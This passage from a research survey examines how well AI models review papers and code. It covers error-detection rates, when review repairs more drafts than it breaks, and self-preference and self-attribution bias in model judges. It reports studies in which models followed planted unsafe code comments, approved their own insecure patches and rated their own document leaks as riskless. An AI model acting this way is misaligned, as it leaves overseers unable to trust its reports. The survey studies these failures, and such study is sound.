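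GPT 5 did best on this harder set. It could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper, and in 39.1% of cases at least one contained the error. Its top-ranked passage contained the error in only 9% of cases. The scoring was fairly lenient, because a model only had to point to the right passage, not explain the mistake. The low recall therefore comes largely from filtering out the easier errors.

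| Study | Planted errors | Best reviewer | Recall | Needed for credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Numbers, mathematics, citations and general issues | GPT-5.5 in machine learning, Skepthical in astrophysics | 81%, 71% | Identifying the error |
| Litvak | Psychology errors, including omissions | GPT-5.5 | 71% | A comment that matches the error |
| Xi and colleagues | Errors that survived a difficulty filter | GPT 5 | 39% | One of ten passages contains the error |
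| Fang and colleagues | Errors of logic | ProReviewer | 27% | A weakness in the final review |
| Alharbi | Contradictions, including in figures | Pixtral-Large | 25% | The right place and the right problem |

Results also vary widely within a single study. In Zubeldia's study of machine-learning papers, recall varied by 53 points across models given the same one-sentence request, and better instructions raised Gemini's recall by 40 points. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the number errors but only 18% of the citation errors with the same instructions. Any one of these differences could account for most of the gap between 25% and 81%.

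The models also differ a lot between studies. *ProReviewer* and Alharbi's audit tested open models, some of them small or old, so their low figures are weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would do on the same papers. A strong model with a good procedure seems likely to find 70% to 90% of numbers or equations that contradict something else in the paper. Recall is probably much lower for omissions and unfamiliar citations. None of these studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

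### Papers written by AI

People wrote most of the papers in these studies, perhaps with some help from AI, and a language model usually planted the errors. Tests on papers that AI wrote are rare. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for AI-written papers at which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the submissions. Their scores agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.48, but this doesn't measure how many errors the models found. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated AI-written papers even after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

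The closest measurement is an audit by Luo and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash could barely tell flawed projects from sound ones when it read only the AI-written paper. This was harder than spotting a contradiction, because some of the faults didn't show in the paper.

Natural errors are harder to count than planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses GPT-5 to list possible mistakes in published AI papers and a second GPT-5 session to remove false alarms. This system can find errors, but nobody knows how many it misses.

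Planted errors may also be easier to find than an AI author's own mistakes. A planted change usually affects one passage and leaves the correct version elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reviewer can notice the contradiction. But if a generator divides by the wrong sample size in its analysis, the same wrong result will appear in the table, the abstract and the conclusion.

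## Is the finished code more correct after a review?

Finding a fault improves a program only if someone repairs it, and a review can also lead to changes that break a working program. Several researchers have therefore counted both repairs and breakages.

### The break-even point

Let a be the share of the generator's drafts that are correct, f the share of incorrect drafts that the review repairs, and r the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Incorrect drafts make up 1 − a of the total, so repairs raise the success rate by (1 − a)f, while breakages lower it by ar. The net effect is:

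change in success rate = (1 − a)f − ar

This is positive only if f / r is greater than a / (1 − a).

Suppose a reviewer repairs half of the incorrect drafts and breaks 10% of the correct ones. If the generator got 120 of 200 drafts right, the reviewer repairs 40 and breaks 12, for a net gain of 28 correct drafts. If the generator got 180 right, the same reviewer repairs 10 and breaks 18, for a net loss of 8.

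Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and shows how quickly it becomes stricter as the generator improves. If the generator is right 75% of the time, f must be more than 3 times r. At 95%, f must be more than 19 times r, so a reviewer that breaks over one in 19 correct drafts does harm even if it repairs every incorrect one. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives the example of a model that is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. This model lowers accuracy if 90% of the answers were right to begin with. A reviewer that improved an older generator's results may therefore worsen those of a newer, more accurate one.

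Scores before and after a review show only the net change. In Huang and colleagues' self-correction test, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have made 8 correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all 9 that were wrong at the start. To tell these cases apart, a study has to record what happened to each answer.

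### Claude and Codex in both roles

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such records for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The generators were Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each drafted a solution to every problem, then reviewed both sets of drafts.

This was static review, so the reviewer could not run anything. It received the problem and the draft, with instructions to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies. It had to return a complete program, either the original or an improved version.

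| Generator | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Passing drafts broken | Final pass rate | Cost per problem | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
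| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |

For a review of Codex's drafts to break even, the reviewer's repair rate had to be 2.5 times its breakage rate. Claude's was 13 times and Codex's was about 9 times, so both made the code more correct overall. For Claude's drafts, the break-even ratio was 10.6. Claude's ratio was exactly that when it reviewed its own drafts, so its reviews made no net difference. Codex's ratio was only 2.4, so its reviews made Claude's code less correct overall.

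With a ratio of 2.4, Codex would have fixed about as many drafts as it broke if the drafts had been as weak as its own. Much of the damage therefore came from giving Codex drafts that were already mostly right. Some also came from Codex breaking a larger share of Claude's passing drafts (12%) than of its own (7%).

Both gains on Codex's drafts are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.001 for Claude's review and 0.022 for Codex's after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse is weaker (p = 0.046). The 30% repair rate for Claude's drafts is very uncertain because only ten of them failed. The difference between the two cross-model pairs, 89.7% and 82.8%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

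Having Claude review Codex's code cost about $1.40 per additional problem solved, and having Codex review its own cost about $0.95. But Claude working alone solved two more problems than Codex did with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost and in less time. For anyone able to choose either model, the best option would have been to have Claude write the code without a review.

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the good pairing, a weaker generator with a stronger reviewer, to a principal engineer checking a junior colleague's work, and advises always using a more capable model as the reviewer. This arrangement makes sense in a company because the principal engineer's time is scarce. Here, Codex's drafts were only four cents cheaper than Claude's, so there was little reason to use the weaker generator.

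Reitich found a similar asymmetry with much weaker models on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it was given Mistral's worked solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama's. The models re-solved each problem instead of reviewing a draft, but the weaker model, given the stronger one's solutions, again did about as well as the stronger model alone.

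### Reviewing or solving again?

Reviewing may have contributed little to Claude's success with Codex's drafts. If Claude had ignored the drafts and solved every problem from scratch, it would have scored about 91%, slightly more than it did as a reviewer.

Codex's review of its own drafts is better evidence that reading a draft helps. Codex reached 84.5% after this review, whereas replacing each draft with a fresh attempt would have left it near 72%. However, there is no comparison with a single, longer attempt. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly before answering, since it took more than twice as long as Codex to write a draft. If so, Codex might have achieved some of the same improvement by spending more time on its first answer.

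Some repairs did not change the program's logic. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the evaluator from reading Codex's solution. A simple script could make format repairs like this, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that they can be mistaken for real corrections. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 repairs were of this kind.

After reading some of the cases, the researchers concluded that Claude tends to keep a draft's structure and repair one detail, while Codex tends to start over. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In one case Codex replaced a working method for finding running medians with a different one, which failed. However, one of its three successful repairs of Claude's code also replaced the whole method, and one of the breakages in its own code came from deleting a single check. The researchers didn't count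 rewrites, and they credit the same careful repair to Claude in one place and to Codex in another.

The instructions may have caused some of the damage. The reviewer always had to return a program, so it never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing. The request to look for inefficiencies also gave it a reason to edit code that already passed.

### Reviewers that object to correct code

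In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how much the instructions affect a model's judgment of code. They gave five models a correct and a faulty short program for each task and asked whether each program met its description. The models were told either to answer only yes or no, to also explain their answer, or to explain and fix any program they rejected. The table shows the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that the models rejected.

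| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 59 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 34 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 | 23 | 34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 | 31 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 87 | 84 |

Every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to supply a fix than when it only answered yes or no. When asked for a fix, the model gave its verdict before writing the explanation, so the extra rejections didn't come from faults found while explaining. The request for a fix seems to have been enough to bias the model toward expecting a fault.

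The longer instructions reduced false approvals. On MBPP, a larger set of simple Python tasks, GPT-4o approved 19 faulty programs when it answered only yes or no, and almost none when it had to explain its answer and fix the code. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. That might be acceptable for safety-critical code, but most teams would get too many objections to code that works.

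Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations given for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the reviewer claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would trigger it. In another 14% the reviewer relied on requirements that weren't in the task, in 13% it claimed errors at the boundaries of a range, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would not have helped much.

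These models are old, and current ones probably reject fewer correct programs this short. A false rejection also does no harm if the proposed fix behaves like the original. Jin and Chen therefore built a filter that runs both versions and overrules the reviewer if the original passes the tests and the fix either fails them or behaves the same. The filter cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, but it used the benchmark's own tests, which could have settled most cases without a reviewer.

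Changing the instructions is an easier remedy. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), written a year earlier by the same two researchers, describes the problem and proposes two sets of instructions that don't ask for a fix. In one, the model lists everything the code is supposed to do and then checks each item. In the other, it summarizes the request and the code separately before comparing them.

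Asking a model to check before it changes anything can also help when it revises its own answers. According to a summary on the website OpenTrain, this instruction reduced the rate at which GPT-4o-mini introduced new errors from 2% to zero. Self-correction had lowered the model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but with the instruction it raised accuracy slightly, by 0.2 points.

When the reviewer first decides whether to intervene, f is the share of incorrect drafts it flags multiplied by the share of those it then repairs. Similarly, the breakage rate r is the share of correct drafts it flags multiplied by the share of those it then breaks. A stricter test for intervening lowers r, but it also lowers f if the reviewer lets real faults through.

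*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes limiting what reviewers may object to. The researchers used AI to write Python libraries that need no outside code. Reviewers who saw only the changes kept suggesting new behavior, and compatibility with the original libraries fell by 5.5 percentage points. The researchers then fixed the specification in advance and accepted only objections based on it or on code quality. Findings per module fell from 19–34 to 4–5, and compatibility stopped falling. If a reviewer thought the specification itself was wrong, a developer decided.

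### What if the reviewer can only comment?

A reviewer that can't edit the code can make it worse only if the generator follows its bad advice. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this arrangement on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised each rejected one once after receiving the reviewer's comments.

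When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was the reviewer, it rejected 27 of the 48 wrong solutions and only one of the 52 right ones. Gemini then repaired 12 wrong solutions and broke none of the right ones, which raised the number of right solutions from 52 to 64. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 41 of the wrong ones but also 18 of the right ones. The number of right solutions rose to 58, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

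Self-review did little harm because Gemini kept its correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases where its own review wrongly rejected it. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had done so in all 18, the final score would have been 43. The same reviewer could therefore do more harm when paired with a generator that follows its advice more often.

The gain with gpt-oss-20b might not carry over to a strong generator. The reviewer repaired 12 of 48 wrong answers, so f is 25%. With a generator as good as Claude was on LiveCodeBench, r would have to stay below 2.4% for review to produce a net gain. The reviewer broke none of the 52 correct answers, which is encouraging, but a reviewer with a true breakage rate of 3%, already above that limit, would have about a one-in-five chance of the same result.

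Comments can also mislead a generator when the reviewer is right that the code is wrong. In Jin and Chen's study, when GPT-4o rejected a faulty HumanEval program, it described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59% of the time. Material meant to help can also lead a generator to break working code. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received supporting material generated by Mistral, it broke 100.

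*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how human developers responded to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. The developers accepted 36% of the comments and rejected 56%. Some of the rejected comments may have been right, but a generator that followed every comment would have made many changes the developers didn't want.

### What if it must show a failing test?

A reviewer that has to show a failing test can't reject a program on a hunch. Access to evidence also makes a large difference when models correct speech transcripts. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that corrected their own transcripts from the text alone introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the error-free ones. With access to the audio, they did so in only 1% to 3%. The samples of error-free transcripts were small, and the models also repaired slightly fewer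 errors with the audio.

A code reviewer must work out the expected result itself, because it has no recording to check against. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the reviewer gets that result wrong. One agent reads a bug report and writes a test without seeing the generator's repair. The test must fail on the original code. If the repair passes the test, the system submits it unchanged; otherwise, the generator can revise it up to five times. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from Python projects.

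| Generator | No test | Tests by the same model | Tests by GPT-5.6 | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 89.7 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22% of its tests both failed on the buggy code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. A wrong test is especially harmful because the generator keeps changing a correct program to pass it, until the program behaves incorrectly. After training Qwen to write better tests, Tao and colleagues raised the share of good ones to 62%, and the untrained generator then fixed 64.1% of the bugs.

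GPT-5.6 improved even though it started above 80%, which suggests that strong models can write tests good enough to help strong generators. But on the harder SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. SWE-bench Pro tasks usually have more official tests, so a single test may have covered too little of the required behavior. The versions with tests also used more compute than the one without.

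*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* reports that when a reviewer used such tests to judge another agent's repairs, 82% of the repairs that failed a generated test were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. About three quarters of the repairs were faulty overall, so a pass was almost no evidence that a repair was correct, and a failure was only slightly stronger evidence that it was faulty. These rates also come from few cases, because the automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 repairs.

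Discarding doubtful tests can prevent some of the damage. *ExeCRE* (2026) estimates the reliability of the programs it generates tests from and uses only programs that score at least 0.95. With GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it sent far fewer correct programs back for correction than two other methods did, and it avoided the early drop in accuracy that such corrections can cause.

A test's usefulness also depends on whether it is based on the request or on the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that models generated for faulty changes while treating the new code as correct. The models wrote between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults into the tests as expected behavior. If a reviewer later fixes one of those faults, the test will fail, and a generator that relies on the test may put the fault back.

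## Do models go easy on their own work?

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it broke as many as it fixed, while Codex's reviews of its own code helped. Neither result shows whether a model is lenient toward itself, because a reviewer can also miss errors through lack of skill. Experiments that test for leniency directly have found three effects, which people often confuse.

| Effect | What the model does | What researchers vary |
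|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Favors its own text over equally good text by others | Who wrote the text |
| Self-attribution bias | Rates a text more favorably when it appears as the model's own | Where the same text appears in the conversation |
| Self-correction blind spot | Leaves an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's | Whether the same error is in the model's reply or the user's message |

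Using another model as the reviewer would avoid self-preference. Having the same model review the work in a new conversation may be enough to avoid the other two effects.

### Does a model prefer its own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose between news summaries without telling them who wrote each one. The models tended to choose their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. Recognition may therefore cause the preference, though a correlation can't prove it. These older models were also inconsistent, with Llama 2 reversing 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places.

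A model may also prefer its own summaries because they are better. Code allows a stricter check, because a program either passes a test or fails it. For *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs would pass each of 5,685 tests. They measured how often each model said a program passed a test that the program had failed, then divided the rate for the model's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5, but close to 1 for several other models.

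The ratio of 20 makes the problem look worse than it is, because it partly reflects how well GPT-5 judged other models' programs. A ratio that high is possible only if GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the tests those programs failed. The gap may also have a cause other than favoritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when reviewing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that much of the self-preference in capable models was deserved, and that the harmful kind appeared mainly on problems the judge itself had trouble solving.

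Hiding which model wrote the work would do little to help when the generator and reviewer share a misreading. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

Several studies of reviewing tasks found little self-preference. *AtomCite* (2026) had models check citations against the cited pages. Claude's detection rate was 4 to 6 percentage points lower on its own errors, GPT showed no gap, and Gemini's errors were the hardest for every reviewer to catch. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents scored 117 AI-written papers, including their own. Codex was the strictest toward every author and Kimi Code the most lenient. Their average scores were 2.8 points apart, a difference that mattered more than any favoritism.

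*Read the Paper, Write the Code* checked whether GPT-5.4 went easy on GPT models when it decided who had caused an error. Claude Opus 4.6 blamed the agents more often than GPT-5.4 did, by 12.8 percentage points for work by GPT models and 10.7 points for work by other models. GPT-5.4 was therefore more lenient on average toward both groups, but only about two points more so toward its own family. For work done in Claude Code, however, Claude blamed the agent less often than GPT-5.4 did, so Claude may have some self-preference.

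### The same patch in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how a model rates the same piece of its own work when that work appears in different places in a conversation. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

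The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none newer than GPT-5, on four main datasets. For the first, the models fixed real bugs in open-source projects and rated whether the patches were correct, and the researchers checked those ratings against the projects' tests. For the second, the researchers planted code comments with instructions to do something unsafe, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. The model then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it. The third contained 200 computer-use situations, such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups, with actions that the model had not chosen. The fourth simulated a company's email system in which the model could leak confidential documents.

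For the bug repairs, the researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. If three correct patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and three faulty ones get 7, 3 and 2, only the 6 and the 7 are in the wrong order among the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random ratings would give 0.5.

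When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared in GPT-5's earlier turn in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated each patch in one reply. The share of correct-faulty pairs in which the faulty patch was rated higher rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for correct ones, which changed their order, so a stricter cutoff would not have solved the problem.

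GPT-5 had the knowledge to judge these patches, since it scored 0.99 in a new conversation. That score also suggests that the faulty patches were easy to spot, because reviewers that only read code usually do much worse. With subtler faults, the loss could be larger or smaller.

In one setting with the unsafe patches, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Every patch in that dataset contained a vulnerability, so all of these approvals were wrong. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

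Longer reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the unsafe code, they found no consistent effect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning on an instruction-following test.

Every model showed self-attribution bias on at least one task, though not on every task. The tasks were short, so the bias may be stronger or weaker after hours of work, when the harness may have replaced early steps with a summary.

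### Why "you wrote this" changes little

Telling a model that somebody else wrote a patch may do little to remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues showed each model the insecure patches in new conversations and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

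Anyone who wants an honest rating should therefore move the work to a new conversation rather than rely on a label. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the main conversation.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels do matter in a more subjective task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. The elements were ready-made sentences, so no set revealed its author's writing style. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but most of the other judges also rated those sets highly. The researchers then adjusted for quality and for each judge's severity, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring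 scores. After these changes, they found no overall self-preference.

The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. For research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the feasibility rating fell slightly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and 0.2 points is about 2% of a ten-point one. The half point in the experiment with insecure patches is 5%, so that experiment could also have had a label effect of similar size. It looked small because moving the patch had a much larger effect.

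### Tests on fixed examples

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, which takes less work than having each model produce its own. To test self-review this way, they insert an example into the conversation as if the model had written it. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches written by GPT-5, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, however, its AUROC fell to 0.89 and 0.92. A developer who saw only Claude's result would miss this drop and conclude that placing patches in the reviewer's own turn does no harm.

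That comparison changes the reviewer, but the researchers also had the models rate one another's work in the same formats. The ratings rose most when the reviewer was the real author. Seven of ten models rated essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own.

The model may notice that an inserted turn isn't its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) traced some of this to the test software, which could add a tag visible to the model but not to a researcher reading the transcript. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim work as theirs if it had succeeded. It might therefore be especially hard to convince a model that an obviously faulty example is its own, but a test of leniency needs faulty examples most.

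In a realistic test, the model must make its own mistakes and then be asked about them. This takes longer because someone has to establish which outputs are wrong. It takes longer still with strong models because they make fewer mistakes.

### Errors that a model would correct for someone else

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. The blind spot compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

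blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that gets 80% right when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that did not reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

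Tsui measured the 64.5% on inserted errors and didn't ask the models to review anything, so we can't conclude from it that models miss 64.5% of their own errors. When Tsui put errors that the models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. If these figures carry over to code review, reviewing in a new conversation will catch only a small share of real errors, which would fit Song's weak result for a fresh session.

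Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In five datasets used to train ordinary models, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% is probably a poor guide to current reviewers, most of which reason before they answer.

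### Does relabeling a claim help?

The company Quilt writes on its blog that a model flags its own mistaken claim far more often when the same text is labeled as someone else's. The blog cites no source, but the description matches an experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026).

In one study, researchers inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the step verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block marked as memory. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task tested, at least one of these versions significantly raised the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the wrong step, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the memory block raised that share from 17% to 70%. Repeating the step inside the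 model's own reasoning raised it only to 23%, so repetition can't explain much of the gain.

Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to flag the error when nobody asked for an audit. Final answers did not improve significantly. Qwen was already right 77% of the time with the error in its own reasoning, compared with 80% with the memory block, so it must often have corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Llama 3.3 70B went from rejecting none of the wrong steps to rejecting 87%, while its correct answers fell from 70% to 57%, a drop that could be due to chance. Explicit rejections still matter in a reviewer, because the generator gets no report of a fault that the reviewer corrects silently.

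The experiment is consistent with the finding that "you wrote this" has little effect, because "relabeling" here meant putting the claim into a different kind of message, and the added text did not say that another author had made it. Khullar and colleagues also found that moving the work had a large effect and naming its author had a small one. A designer who follows Quilt's wording might change only the stated author, and neither experiment suggests that this would help much.

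The wording around the claim had some influence. Qwen rejected 70% of the wrong steps when they were tagged "memory" and 30% when they had a nonsense tag instead. In a related test, telling Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate at which it adopted wrong claims from 3% to 70%. A harness that presents the generator's work as already checked could therefore undo the benefit of a separate conversation.

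### Familiar text or commitment?

One explanation for self-preference is that models favor predictable text, and a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. This can't explain self-attribution bias, because the text is the same in both places. The story experiment by Chae and colleagues is also evidence against this explanation. Each model chose story elements in recognizable ways, so its own sets should have been the most familiar to it, but it didn't favor them without labels. However, a set of ready-made sentences may be a weak test of familiarity with a model's own prose or code.

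Models may also favor work they recognize as theirs. Pombal and colleagues again found a link between recognition and self-preference, but recognition seems to be poor for code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models correctly identified their own programs only 49% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version of the test listed the authors' names in the same order as the programs, and most models scored 86% to 99% from that clue alone.

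*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models stick to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice, supposedly from another model, and could change its answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, with rates of 33.2% when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In an easy task, Gemma changed a wrong answer inserted as its own 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

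Here the stated author did matter. Perhaps a label can weaken an existing commitment but can't create one in a new conversation, and the labels on the insecure patches appeared in new conversations. Labels that only distinguish between outside sources seem to matter less. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a wrong draft led GPT-4o-mini to abandon a correct answer in 25% to 28% of cases, whether the draft was attributed to "a teammate", to "an unverified tool" or to no source.

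Training may make models look committed to their earlier answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that models get much more practice responding to messages from others than objecting to their own earlier reasoning. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting that pattern toward what it was for errors in the user's message made the models correct more of their own errors. But who made the error and where it appeared in the conversation always changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

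A model that has committed to an answer can still be swayed by criticism. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma advice that contradicted its visible answer, it switched 39% of the time. After they allowed for the confidence boost from seeing its own answer, its confidence fell about twice as much as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. A generator that checks its own work too leniently may still give in too readily when a reviewer wrongly objects.

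## Do different models miss the same errors?

Using a reviewer model from a different company prevents it from favoring its own writing, but it will still approve any error that both models miss. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on which errors it misses as well as how many.

Song's experiment with 150 planted errors can be used to check this. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the material, found 56 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Claude therefore missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, the number of errors that both missed should be about:

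150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

| | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both found | 35 | 24 |
| Only one found | 50 | 72 |
| Both missed | 65 | 54 |

Together the two reviews found 85 errors. Based on their separate scores, they would have found about 96 if each had missed errors independently of the other. The second review was still well worth having, despite this overlap in what they missed.

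The 11 extra joint misses could arise simply because some errors are hard for any reader, even if the two models share no peculiar weakness. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, with no other connection between them. Each finds 50 errors, so the calculation above predicts 25 joint misses, but they would actually both miss about 34, 2 of them easy and 32 hard. Switching to a different model may avoid a weakness peculiar to the first, but catching a hard error takes a better reviewer or more information.

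### Reviewing twice with one model or once with each of two

Song compared ten review conditions on 30 pieces of work, in 900 sessions. Each piece contained five planted errors, each of a different type, from wrong facts to missing functionality. The table gives averages per session, in percent. "Work alone" means the reviewer did not see the user's original request.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
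|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4, work alone | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work alone | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, new session, work alone | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work alone | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
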